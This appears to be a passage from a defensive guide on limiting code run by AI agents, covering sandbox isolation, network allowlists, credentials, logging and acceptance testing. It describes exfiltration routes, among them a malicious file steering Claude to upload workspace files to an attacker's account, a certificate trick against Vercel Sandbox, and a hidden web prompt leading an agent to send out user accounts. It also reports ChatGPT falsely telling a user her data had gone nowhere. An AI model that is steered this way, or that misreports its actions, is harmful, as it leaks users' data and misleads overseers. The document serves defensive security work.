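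Anthropic later added a limit in the network after someone outside the company reported the same route in Cowork, where a malicious file got Claude to upload files from the user's workspace to an attacker's account. The limit is a proxy, a program inside Cowork's virtual machine that all such requests must pass through. The proxy accepts only the access token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works even if Claude tries to use it. It also blocks certain instructions for Anthropic's servers to fetch material from elsewhere.

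This is close to Rehberger's 2025 suggestion that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. InfoQ describes the change for Cowork and mentions no real victims. It is less clear whether Claude's file creation feature now has the same check. In late November 2026, Anthropic still listed api.anthropic.com among the addresses that feature could contact. The listing doesn't prove that the old route is open, because Anthropic could be checking the keys there as well, but a company with sensitive files should ask Anthropic whether it does this.

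### Claude's default network settings

The ways data can leave Claude's file creation feature depend partly on the customer's plan. The table gives the defaults Anthropic published as of 23 November 2026.

| Plan | Code execution | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | On | On, for approved package sources |
| Team | On | Unclear, because Anthropic describes it as off in one place and as on for package managers in another |
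| Enterprise | On for new organisations | Off for new organisations |

Team owners should check the actual setting under "Capabilities" in the organisation's settings. Owners of older Enterprise organisations should too, because the published default covers only new ones.

Owners on both plans can turn network access off, allow package managers only, add particular domains, or allow the whole internet except addresses Anthropic blocks for legal reasons. Anthropic calls the last option the riskiest.

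The name "Package managers only" is still misleading. The approved list includes Anthropic's own addresses and the sites that distribute software for Python, JavaScript, Rust and Ubuntu, but it also includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on the list would allow attacks like his, though he didn't demonstrate one.

In research tests, the AI testing company Lasso Security took data from an agent running under the default rules of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, the attacks used things the sandbox deliberately permits, such as GitHub and package installation, and broke none of its rules. The researchers also changed a file that shapes the agent's later behaviour. The rules restricted where the agent could send data but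 provided no way to distinguish an ordinary upload from theft.

Anthropic explains in its guide that connected MCP servers can still communicate whatever the network setting is, so it goes too far when it says there that turning network access off removes the risk of data leaving the sandbox "entirely". If the manager has connected her email through MCP, Claude may be able to put customer data in a message even when its code has no network access. The Zenity findings are another reason to doubt the claim, because they show that Anthropic's filter once missed traffic it should have stopped. Zenity used the default configuration, so the findings don't show whether lookups also got out with network access off.

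Turning network access off is still the best choice for a task like the refund question, because it blocks access to GitHub, Anthropic's file storage and every package site. The owner then has to review only the connected services.

### An approved server that contacts a stranger

In Rehberger's attack, the data went to an account on the approved service. A finding from October 2026 suggests that an approved server can also forward data to an address that isn't on the approved list.

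The finding concerns Vercel Sandbox, which developers use to run code written by agents. Its network controls are more thorough than many. As Tuttle explains, the firewall runs outside the virtual machine, so the code can't change it. When the code starts an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the requested site's name and checks it against the allowlist before connecting. It also checks domain name lookups against the list, so lookups for unapproved domains shouldn't get out. The firewall doesn't decrypt ordinary connections to approved sites.

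Vercel was confident enough in the design to offer $1 million in a public hacking contest from 18 August to 1 September 2026. About six weeks later, the security startup AIR published a way to get data out.

One method uses digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity when they connect. A certificate can contain web addresses for more information, and some servers contact those addresses while checking it. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR designed a certificate that, when sent to an approved server, could make that server contact the attacker's server. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server, so its own traffic looked normal.

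The only account of Vercel's response comes from Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, who said Vercel had told his team that it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack but couldn't rule it out. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be old; if so, it was probably there during the contest.

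AIR sells security for agents, and Smalley's article includes no independent confirmation of its account. The method also works only if an approved server behaves in a particular way, so the risk depends on the allowlist. Even so, a company that uses Vercel Sandbox for confidential data should find out whether Vercel has released a fix, and until then should keep its allowlist as short as possible.

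### What each allowed service adds to the code's reach

Code that can reach a service on the allowlist can also use that service's functions. It can save files to a service that offers file storage, or use a service that fetches web pages to get pages from sites that the environment's firewall blocks.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reached the internet through a package service their sandbox allowed, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026).

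The same reasoning applies to much more ordinary lists. Suppose the shop's developer lets the code that handles refunds and deliveries connect to four destinations. The table shows why he might add each one and what else it could do.

| Allowed destination | Why the developer allowed it | What else the code might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | To call the model | Store files in the account of anyone whose key it has |
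| GitHub | To download free software | Save customer data in a stranger's account |
| A package service | To install libraries | Reach the wider internet, if the service has a flaw that lets it relay requests |
| The courier's website | To check deliveries | Put customer data in a delivery note that an outsider can read |

For each destination, the reviewer needs to know who can open an account there, whether it accepts uploads or messages, and whether it contacts other addresses on behalf of its users. The reviewer records the answers in the same inventory as the files and credentials. A service that only the shop's staff can use is much safer than one where an attacker can open an account, even if both do the same job.

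The owner of a service can usually answer the questions about accounts and uploads. The question about other addresses is harder because the contact may be an unplanned side effect, as with AIR's certificate. The developer can avoid that uncertainty for the refund question because it needs none of the four destinations. The file is already in the environment, and the program only has to add up the numbers.

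## Limiting what the code can do

A developer should first decide whether the task needs code at all, and then deal with credentials, isolation, network access and files, in that order, because early limits can reduce or remove the need for later ones. For example, an agent with no code tool doesn't need a sandbox for code, and a program that never holds a password can't leak one. Approval prompts can cover the remaining exceptions.

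All of these except the prompts work without relying on a person's or the model's judgement. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, draws on six months of attacks on agents by the company's security testers. The defence they met most often was an instruction to the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. They regularly got past both, in some cases just by claiming to be administrators.

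### Does the task need code?

If the manager asks every Monday which products customers return most, the developer can build the fixed refund tool and leave the code tool out. A hidden instruction then couldn't make the agent open another file. NVIDIA calls arbitrary code execution the "single highest-impact risk" in an agent that an attacker can reach, and advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible.

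A fixed tool is less flexible than letting the agent write code. If the manager wants to know whether refunds rise after a sale, the developer has to build another tool. To decide which tools to build, the developer can look at last month's questions. If three or four fixed tools would have answered most of them, the developer can build those and keep code for a separate agent with tighter limits.

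An agent without a code tool can still run code if another of its tools does so. The developer may therefore also have to switch off filtering in web search and block Playwright's script tools. Another program may later run files that the agent writes, so the agent should be able to write only to folders where nothing runs the contents.

The developer also has to decide who may use the agent. The most common failure NVIDIA found was an agent that held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. NVIDIA ranks restricting access as the most important limit. It keeps a curious colleague from using the agent, but it doesn't block an instruction in the returns form, because that arrives with the manager's request.

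### Keys that stay outside the environment

A separate role for each task limits what an attacker gains from taking over the code. In the invented inventory, changing the role cut the number of items the refund program could access from 71 to one. Separate roles take more work to maintain, since ten tasks need ten roles, and a program stops with an error whenever its role lacks a permission it needs. Developers may be tempted to fix such an error by granting access to everything.

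Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen key is useful, but they do little to prevent damage before the key expires. A program can copy a large database in 15 minutes. NVIDIA therefore recommends revoking a key as soon as the task is finished, rather than letting it expire.

The strongest arrangement keeps the key out of the environment altogether, as Cloudflare's Code Mode does. Suppose the refund program needs to check a delivery on the courier's website. It sends the request, without the key, to a proxy outside the environment. The proxy checks that the request only looks up a delivery, adds the courier's key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

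Without the check, an attacker's code could still change delivery addresses in the shop's name. The proxy also holds all the keys, so the developer has to protect it well. If the proxy intercepts encrypted requests, the code environment has to trust a certificate that the developer installs.

NVIDIA advises against keeping keys in environment variables wherever an agent can run commands. Blocking the network doesn't make the keys safe. When network limits stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending credentials out directly, the testers often got the agent to reveal them in its chat replies.

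Browser logins are harder to keep away from the agent. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service in which the agent stops at a login page and a person takes over the browser to type the password. The agent never needs the password, but once the person has logged in, the agent can do whatever the website allows that account to do. The paper labels its evaluation "with hypothetical data", so its performance figures aren't evidence of how well this works.

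Playwright can replace passwords with placeholders in the text the model receives, which keeps them from appearing in the conversation by accident. Playwright's *Configuration* describes this as "a convenience, not a security boundary". A separate browser profile with few logins gives much more protection.

### What separates the code from the host

The safety of the machine the code runs on, and of other customers' data on it, depends on isolation rather than on narrow credentials. A program opens a file or sends data by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in what handles that request.

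A language-level filter examines the code before it runs and rejects forbidden commands, or removes risky functions from the language. If the code then runs inside the application, nothing isolates the application from it. Filters take few resources and catch some accidents, but Python offers many ways to reach the same function. According to daily.dev's summary of NVIDIA's case study on the PandasAI flaw, attackers could get past the filters by using functions from trusted libraries. Scanning also made only a small difference in Ba and colleagues' tests.

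WebAssembly runs a program in its own block of memory and lets it call only the functions that the surrounding application supplies. The program can't open files, for example, unless the application supplies a function for that. This separation depends on the software that runs WebAssembly and on which functions the developer supplies. ChatGPT's Canvas, for example, let code running in WebAssembly reach the internet. Some Python libraries don't work in WebAssembly, so it suits simple charts and small tables better than large analyses.

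A container gives a program its own view of files, other programs and the network, but the host's kernel still handles the program's system calls. Code in the container may be able to exploit a kernel flaw to take over the host. NVIDIA points out that Docker shares this weakness with the sandboxes built into macOS and Windows and with Bubblewrap, a lightweight sandbox for Linux.

gVisor, which Anthropic uses for Claude's file creation feature, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the real one. The host's kernel is therefore much less exposed, but programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't work at all. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says its protection may be weaker than that of a virtual machine.

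A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep its memory apart from the host's. Code that takes over that kernel needs another flaw to escape the microVM. The host has to support hardware virtualization, which not every rented server does. A virtual machine doesn't protect folders it shares with the host, as the July 2026 report on Cowork showed.

Developers sometimes choose weaker isolation because they expect the stronger kind to be slow. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give these approximate start-up times:

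| Method | What handles the code's system calls | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The host's kernel, with rules and a supervisor | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail | The host's kernel, with fewer functions available | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | A separate kernel in the virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | 200 ms |
| Docker container | The host's kernel | 300 ms |

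Wang and Zheng describe how they timed Sandlock and Docker but not the other three, so the figures for those three are rough. Even so, the microVM starts faster than the Docker container and isolates the code better. A single call to a model often takes longer than any of these start-up times, so speed is a poor reason to choose weaker isolation for one refund question. Start-up time matters more when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute.

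### Sandlock

Sandlock is for agents that run many short commands on someone's own Linux computer. It doesn't need administrator rights or a container image. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the software. The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary.

Sandlock divides its rules by when they can be decided. Before a program starts, the developer knows which folders it may read, which it may change and which network ports it may use. Sandlock gives these fixed rules to Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel that restricts programs, and the kernel enforces them directly. A second kernel feature, seccomp, blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover.

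Some decisions, such as whether a program may connect to a particular address, can only be made while the program is running. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. If it let the original call continue after the check, another part of the sandboxed program could change the address first. When Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the call.

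In 20 runs on a workstation with a laptop processor, Sandlock added a median of about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Docker's total time was about 44 times as long as Sandlock's. The database program Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, but only about 76% as fast in Docker. When the supervisor had to check network traffic, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but an agent that waits a tenth of a second or more for an outside service won't be noticeably slower.

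Wang and Zheng also tested whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right things, and it passed all ten checks. The checks were simple, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and did not include attempts by skilled attackers to break out.

Sandlock can hold back a program's changes to files until someone accepts or discards them, which would help with tasks that an ordinary sandbox handles badly. After the photo-renaming script ran, the manager would have seen 40 photos in the preview instead of the thousand she expected, and she could have discarded the changes.

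Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. Suppose the shop sends its supplier a weekly count of returned kettles. One stage reads the refund file and has no network access. It passes the count to a second stage, which can contact the supplier but can't open the file. An instruction hidden in the file could still make the first stage pass on an email address instead of the count. Sandlock doesn't control what one stage passes to the next, so the developer should add a check that the value is a whole number.

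Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and relies on the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng don't claim that it protects against kernel flaws. For services where hostile customers share a machine, they say "a microVM remains the right answer". An online shop that lets the public ask questions about data is closer to that case than to the case of an analyst working on her own laptop.

### Network access and name lookups

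Data can still leave a well-isolated environment, so the developer should block all outgoing traffic except what the task needs. The developer should set these rules outside the environment, where the code can't change them. NVIDIA's testers report some evidence that network limits help even after an attack succeeds. When an agent had strict limits, the testers had to send every command through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They often had to start again when the model began to refuse.

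AWS advises customers to use AgentCore's VPC mode for complete isolation and, according to Unit 42, says they can add its DNS firewall to stop data from leaving in name lookups. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the interpreter in VPC mode has no internet access unless the company sets up a route for it. But the private network's standard resolver will still look up outside names. The DNS firewall compares each name with a list before the lookup leaves the network.

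Gebala (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026) ran the same program in each mode on 26 April 2026, eleven days after AWS closed the lookup channel in Sandbox mode.

| Setting | Lookups of outside names | Outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Worked | Anywhere |
| Sandbox | Failed | Amazon S3 only |
| VPC | Worked | Only services connected to the private network |
| VPC with DNS firewall | Failed | Only services connected to the private network |

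Without the firewall, VPC mode was therefore worse than Sandbox mode in one important respect. In March, an expert quoted by Infosecurity Magazine urged companies to move critical data from Sandbox to VPC mode immediately. A company that did so without adding the firewall may have kept open a channel that AWS has since closed in Sandbox mode. Gebala showed that outside lookups worked, but he didn't set up a server to receive data, so he didn't show that a file arrived. Working lookups are still reason enough to add the firewall, because the name being looked up can itself carry the data.

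His firewall allowed every name ending in amazonaws.com. Anyone can rent storage under that domain, and AWS advises customers to allow specific addresses rather than broad categories. If the code needs S3, the company can also attach a policy to the private connection between its network and S3 that limits the connection to the company's own storage buckets. Limiting the interpreter's role wouldn't be enough, because code could upload a file with a key the attacker supplied, as in Rehberger's attack on Claude.

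VPC mode can also let the code reach more, because it may put the code on the same network as the company's databases. AWS controls this with security groups, which are lists of permitted connections. The security group in Gebala's test allowed all outgoing traffic. A developer who moves the refund program into the shop's private network should allow only the connections the program needs, and it may need none.

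The cost is small for most companies. Gebala prices the basic firewall at $0.60 per million lookups. The advanced rules, which try to detect data hidden in lookups, cost $0.16 an hour, or about $115 for a 30-day month. Private connections to other AWS services add hourly and per-gigabyte charges, according to AWS's *Network architecture*. Setup takes more effort. Gebala's first three attempts timed out, and the first cause he found was a missing security group rule. For a task that reads one file, Sandbox mode with a narrow role may well be better.

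Firewalls that check the site name at the start of an encrypted connection can also be bypassed. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, warns that an agent could look up a blocked site's numeric address and connect to it directly, so it recommends adding the DNS firewall. A program that already has the address doesn't need a lookup, so the network should also refuse connections that don't name an approved site.

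Browser agents need the web, but AgentCore can restrict them with the policies that companies already use to manage Chrome. HKU SPACE's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026), another copy of an AWS post, presents these policies as a way to stop an agent from visiting unauthorised sites, saving passwords or downloading files outside approved workflows. Playwright has its own list of allowed sites, but the list doesn't apply when one site redirects the browser to another. For real isolation, Playwright's guidance is to rely on the permissions of the program that uses it.

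### Files outside the workspace

In January 2026, NVIDIA's security testers published a list of limits for agents that run commands. They consider three of them mandatory:

- Block network access except to known destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is meant to work.
- Block writing to settings files everywhere, including inside the workspace.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the harness can't follow what a program does after it starts. Suppose the harness allows the agent to run `python tidy.py` because Python is on its list of approved programs. The script then starts a second program, which changes a start-up file in the manager's home folder. The harness checked only the first command. The operating system checks every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it, so an operating system rule protecting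 that file would have stopped the change.

The rules don't have to be the same for every file. NVIDIA suggests four levels, which might look like this on the manager's laptop:

| Files | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start-up files and saved logins | Always blocked, even if she approves |
| The photo folder, apart from settings files | The agent can read and change files freely |
| The shop's logo on a shared drive | The agent can read this one file |
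| Everything else | The agent must ask each time |

NVIDIA lists blocking the agent from reading files outside the workspace as recommended, not mandatory. That may be reasonable for a programmer's agent, which often needs settings and tools from elsewhere on the computer. In office work, though, reading the wrong file can be enough to cause harm. An agent that opens the payroll folder can put a salary in its answer without changing any file or using the network. Companies that use agents for office work should treat limits on reading as mandatory too.

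Even limits set by the operating system leave gaps if they apply only to commands. In many products, the agent's own file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends putting all of them inside. Where a product doesn't allow this, as with the file tools in Cowork's local sessions, an administrator has to find out separately what each component outside the sandbox can change.

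The limits also don't protect files inside the workspace, because the agent needs to change those. The photo-renaming script would have destroyed 960 photos without breaking any rule in the table, so a backup is still necessary.

Old files are another problem, since an environment that lasts for months collects passwords, downloads and copies of earlier work. NVIDIA advises deleting the environment after each task or rebuilding it regularly, for example every week. This adds some set-up time and removes anything a later task might have reused.

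NVIDIA bases its guidance on its testers' experience and gives no success rates for attacks with and without each limit, so "mandatory" reflects expert judgement rather than measurement. A sandbox can nominally follow the guidance but have rules that are too broad, as Lasso Security showed with NVIDIA's own OpenShell.

### Approval by habit

NVIDIA wants the user to approve each action outside the limits, each time it comes up. If the harness remembers approvals, approving a harmless change to a start-up file today can allow a malicious change to the same file next week. But repeated requests can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, a drop in attention that the company had noticed among Claude Code's users.

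Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An Anthropic test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. According to Hyrax, participants stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and was equally effective throughout the session.

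These results support replacing routine prompts with an automatic check, but the check still let 116 dangerous commands through, so it isn't a substitute for a sandbox. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the check the default in its own product. NVIDIA warns that models that review commands tend to approve ordinary-looking ones, such as installing a library, even when an attacker has chosen the library.

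The best way to make permission prompts useful is to have fewer of them. An agent that can work freely inside firm limits has to ask only before going outside them. Anthropic acknowledges that a sandbox takes effort to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

People also seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Some of those users may have wanted a different approach, but people don't approve plans as automatically as they approve commands.

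This suggests it is better for the manager to approve a list of proposed refunds than a program. The program can produce the list, and the harness can show her the order numbers, names, amounts and total. After she approves the list, a fixed tool pays exactly those refunds.

If an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to answer an approval request. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code with the standard settings deny any action that needs approval during unattended runs, unless the developer has allowed it beforehand. This may leave a task unfinished, but that is usually easier to fix than an action nobody approved.

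### The limits on the refund task

The shop's developer builds a fixed tool for the Monday question and keeps code execution for the manager's less predictable ones. Before each code task, a short program that he wrote himself copies only the date, product and quantity from refunds.csv into a new file. The application puts this file into a new AgentCore session that has no role and runs in Sandbox mode. The application stops any program that runs for more than a minute or uses too much memory.

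| What goes wrong | What limits the damage | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A customer types an instruction into the returns form | The copy has no reason column | An instruction could arrive in another document |
| The code looks for the order database | It has no role and no password | Nothing, unless the database accepts connections without a login |
| The code tries to send out customer data | The copy has no names or addresses, and only S3 is reachable | Refund figures could reach someone else's S3 storage |
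| The code uses a flaw in its kernel | The microVM has its own kernel | A further flaw could let it reach the host |
| The program overwrites the file | It has only a copy | The manager has to ask again |
| The program never finishes | The application stops it after a minute | The manager gets no answer |
| The program counts units when she meant refunds | None of these limits | She orders fewer of the wrong product |

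Removing columns takes only a few lines of code and probably protects customers' privacy more than any other limit in the table. It works even if the sandbox fails, because there are no email addresses to steal. VPC mode with a DNS firewall could also close the remaining route through S3, but the extra work may not be worth it for a file that contains only products, dates and quantities.

The choice changes if the manager asks why customers return the kettle, because the program then needs the reason column, which may contain personal details and hostile instructions. The developer can still leave out names, email addresses and order numbers, but protection now depends more on the blocked network and the missing role, and closing the route through S3 becomes easier to justify.

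## Recording what ran and testing the limits

The manager gets the same answer about travel kettles whether the limits on the refund program held or failed. To find out which, a reviewer needs details that no single log contains: what code ran, what data it received, what other programs it started, which files it opened or changed, which network names it used and which credential it acted under.

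| What the reviewer needs | What can record it | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The harness, or the provider's API if the provider runs the tool | Scripts already on disk, and code the program downloads |
| The inputs | The application that copies files into the environment | Anything the program fetches for itself |
| Processes and local files | The operating system of the code environment | The reason for each action |
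| Names and addresses contacted | The resolver and firewall outside the environment | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| The credential | The service that accepted it | Which task used it, if several tasks share it |

The credential row is another reason to give each task its own role. If ten tasks share one role, the cloud account's log shows that the role opened the payroll file but not which task was using the role.

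### Matching the request to the action

A harness log might record that the agent ran a script successfully, and the operating system's log might record that some process opened a file, but neither would record that a sentence on a web page led to both.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents monitoring software that links an agent's messages to its activity on the computer. The software uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. One set of probes reads the messages between the agent and the model inside the encryption library, where they are still plain text. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections.

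The software links a message to an action by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for behaviour that doesn't fit the task.

In one test, a programming agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model correctly concluded that the actions didn't match the task. This was a single staged attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the software misses attacks or raises false alarms.

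The monitoring slowed three programming tasks, each run three times, by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. A slowdown this small is a weak reason not to record processes and files.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because the shop can install such software on its own Linux server but not in the kernel beneath a container that OpenAI or Anthropic runs. The software would also reveal little about scripts inside a web page, since it would record only that the browser contacted a site it already had open.

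### A search record with a part missing

Anthropic's web search tool is a good example of a partial record. If Claude's code searches for a recall of the travel kettle, the response contains an entry like this one, shortened and with invented identifiers:

```json
{
  "type": "server_tool_use",
  "id": "search-7",
  "name": "web_search",
  "input": { "query": "travel kettle recall" },
  "caller": {
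    "type": "code_execution_20260120",
    "tool_id": "run-3"
  }
}
```

The caller field shows that a program made the search. According to Anthropic, the tool_id identifies the code execution call, so the reviewer can trace a suspicious query to the run that produced it. If Claude had searched without code, the caller type would be "direct".

Developers can change response_inclusion from "full", the default as of November 2026, to "excluded". This removes the query and results of every search made by code that has finished running. Direct searches stay in the response, as do searches from code that paused before it finished. The log can therefore contain several searches and look complete when most of the searches that ran are missing.

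The response also includes web_search_requests, a count of searches used for billing. If the count is twelve and the log holds three searches, nine are probably missing from the log. Anthropic says that each search counts as one use, but doesn't explicitly say that this field includes searches made by code, so a developer should test this.

The full record gives each search result's address, title and age, but Anthropic encrypts the text. A reviewer who suspects a hidden instruction has to visit the page, which may have changed since the search.

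### What AWS records

AWS's *AgentCore generated built-in tools observability data* describes several kinds of log that developers have to turn on for Code Interpreter. Application logs contain the request and response of each call, which should include the code. Spans, which are timed records of each operation, include the session, duration and any error type, but not the code. Usage logs give each session's processor time and memory use second by second.

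It is less clear where the program's printed output ends up. AWS's *Observability* says that console logs aren't available in CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, and that each call returns its output directly. The application should therefore save both the code and the output rather than assume AWS has kept them.

An Anthropic response can show which run made a search, and an AWS application log can show the text of a program, but neither lists the processes the program started or the files it opened. AWS's usage logs can give indirect signs of unexpected activity, such as a refund question that keeps a processor busy for an hour. The usage figures can arrive up to 60 minutes late, so they are more useful for investigating a program than for stopping it.

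Some agents reach their tools through AgentCore's gateway. AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events* notes that the account log redacts request and response contents for data events, so a reviewer can see that a call took place but not what data it carried.

### Logs that start out empty

An agent that works in the user's own folders may not produce a useful log until someone sets one up. Cowork sends no events to a company's monitoring system until an administrator enters an address to send them to, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. OpenTelemetry is a common standard for such records. In November 2026, this monitoring was available only on the Team and Enterprise plans.

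By default, current versions of Cowork record the name of each tool, whether it succeeded, how long it took and whether the user approved it. They leave out the user's request, the tool's inputs and the paths of individual files. If Cowork renamed the shop's product photos, the log could show forty successful actions in a connected folder without naming any of the photos.

Administrators can add the missing details with a setting called content capture, but it covers only sessions started from the desktop app. Sessions started on the web or a phone, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, still produce records without contents.

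Other products may have similar gaps, even if they support OpenTelemetry. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development in April 2026, requires products to record the type of operation and the provider's name, but makes recording messages to and from the model opt-in, so the logs may contain no code.

Enterprise customers can also get transcripts of Cowork sessions through a beta feature. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says the transcripts include prompts, replies, and the contents of web and MCP tool calls. It doesn't mention shell commands, so an administrator should run one and check whether it appears in the transcript. Administrators have to turn on recording before employees get access, because Anthropic warns that earlier activity can't be added later.

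Full logs create a new risk because they may hold the customer data that the developer kept out of the code environment. The company should store them where the agent's role can't read or change them, and delete them on a schedule.

### Why the check has to come from outside

After a user's medical data had reached a server run by researchers, ChatGPT told her that the data hadn't gone anywhere. A model has access only to what appears in its context, and a program can send data without printing anything about it.

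A "network disabled" label or a failed connection proves little either. AgentCore's environment reported no network access while name lookups were reaching BeyondTrust's server.

Records kept inside the environment are weak evidence too. If model-written code runs as root, it may be able to change or delete them. Better evidence comes from systems the code can't control, such as the server that would receive the data or the storage service that holds a forbidden file.

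### An acceptance test for the refund agent

The shop's developer can test the limits with marker data, invented information that should never appear outside its original place. He also needs a decoy key, preferably a working key to an empty test account with no permissions, because the service can log any attempt to use it. A made-up string would be just as harmless, but the shop might never learn that someone had tried it.

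He should run the test only on systems the shop owns. If the shop rents a service, it owns the account but not the machines the service runs on, so he should first read the provider's rules on security testing.

1. Make a copy of the application with the same model, tools, roles and network settings, but only invented data.
2. Plant a different marker in each place. One could be a customer's email address in refunds.csv, at a domain the shop owns. Another could be an unusual name in a payroll file that the task doesn't need. The fake key goes in the application's own settings.
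3. Set off each alarm by hand. Open the payroll file, try the fake key, and contact the shop's test server from an ordinary computer. If the logs show nothing, they aren't working, and a quiet test would mean nothing.
4. Run a harmless program in the code environment that tries to open the payroll file, load a page from the test server and look up a name under the shop's test domain. Check the results in the storage and server logs, not in the program's error messages.
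5. Ask the agent to do ordinary work, with different questions, files and wording. Include a file that makes the first program fail, because the agent may try something unexpected on its second attempt.
6. Search the answers, output files, logs, sent email and connected drives for the markers.

The email address in refunds.csv is there to test the developer's own program, which should copy only the date, product and quantity into the code environment. If the address appears there, that program has failed, even if nothing left the sandbox.

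A search for markers can miss data that a program has compressed or encoded, so any contact with an unexpected destination should count as a failure, even if the search finds no markers.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A customer's email address appears in the code environment or an answer | The copying step failed, or the agent found the original file |
| The storage log shows that the code opened the payroll file | The role is too broad |
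| The test account records an attempt to use the fake key | The code, or someone who received its output, has the key |
| The test server receives a request or name lookup | The network limits have a gap |
| A program is still running after the task ends | The application didn't stop the program or close the session |
| A settings file or a file outside the workspace has changed | The limits on writing don't cover every tool |
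| One user's marker appears in another user's session | The users share an environment or stored files |
| The provider counts more searches than the log contains | The log omits searches made by code |

If the agent tries to open the payroll file and is refused, the limit worked. The attempt still needs an explanation, because a question about kettles gives the agent no reason to open that file.

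### What 300 clean runs prove

If the developer runs 300 ordinary tasks and sees no sign of failure, the failure rate could still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the method to surgeons who had reported operations without serious complications. If each task fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tasks all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

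(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The calculation uses the formula for repeated exposure to hostile items, solved for the rate instead of the risk.

| Clean runs | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
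| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After 300 runs without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A business that runs 1,000 tasks a month could still have about ten failures a month.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a risk of between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100.

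The bound requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Asking the same question about the same file 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. The tasks should resemble a random sample of employees' real requests, and each should start in a fresh session so that one run can't affect the next.

If one of the 300 tasks fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%, but the developer should find the cause before calculating anything. A single leaked key may be serious enough to reject the design.

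### An attacker who adapts, and changes after the test

The 1% bound doesn't apply to an attacker, because he doesn't choose tasks at random and his chance of success can change as he improves his text after each attempt.

Ordinary tasks may also never trigger the weakness an attacker would use. No normal refund program needs to look up a strange domain name, so all 300 runs could show no problems in an environment that allows such lookups. The harmless program in step 4 checks whether they are allowed, but it can find only the gaps the developer thought to test.

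To measure resistance to hostile instructions, the shop needs testers who change their approach when an attempt fails. They should report how many attempts they made and how many techniques they used. Even if no attack succeeds, the developer should limit the role as if one eventually will.

A test result also applies only to the version the developer tested. He should repeat step 4 after any change to the environment, role, network rules or connected services. A hosted provider can also change its environment without any action by the shop. According to BeyondTrust, AWS did this when it withdrew its first fix for AgentCore's name lookups. The harmless program takes little time to run, so he can schedule it every day.

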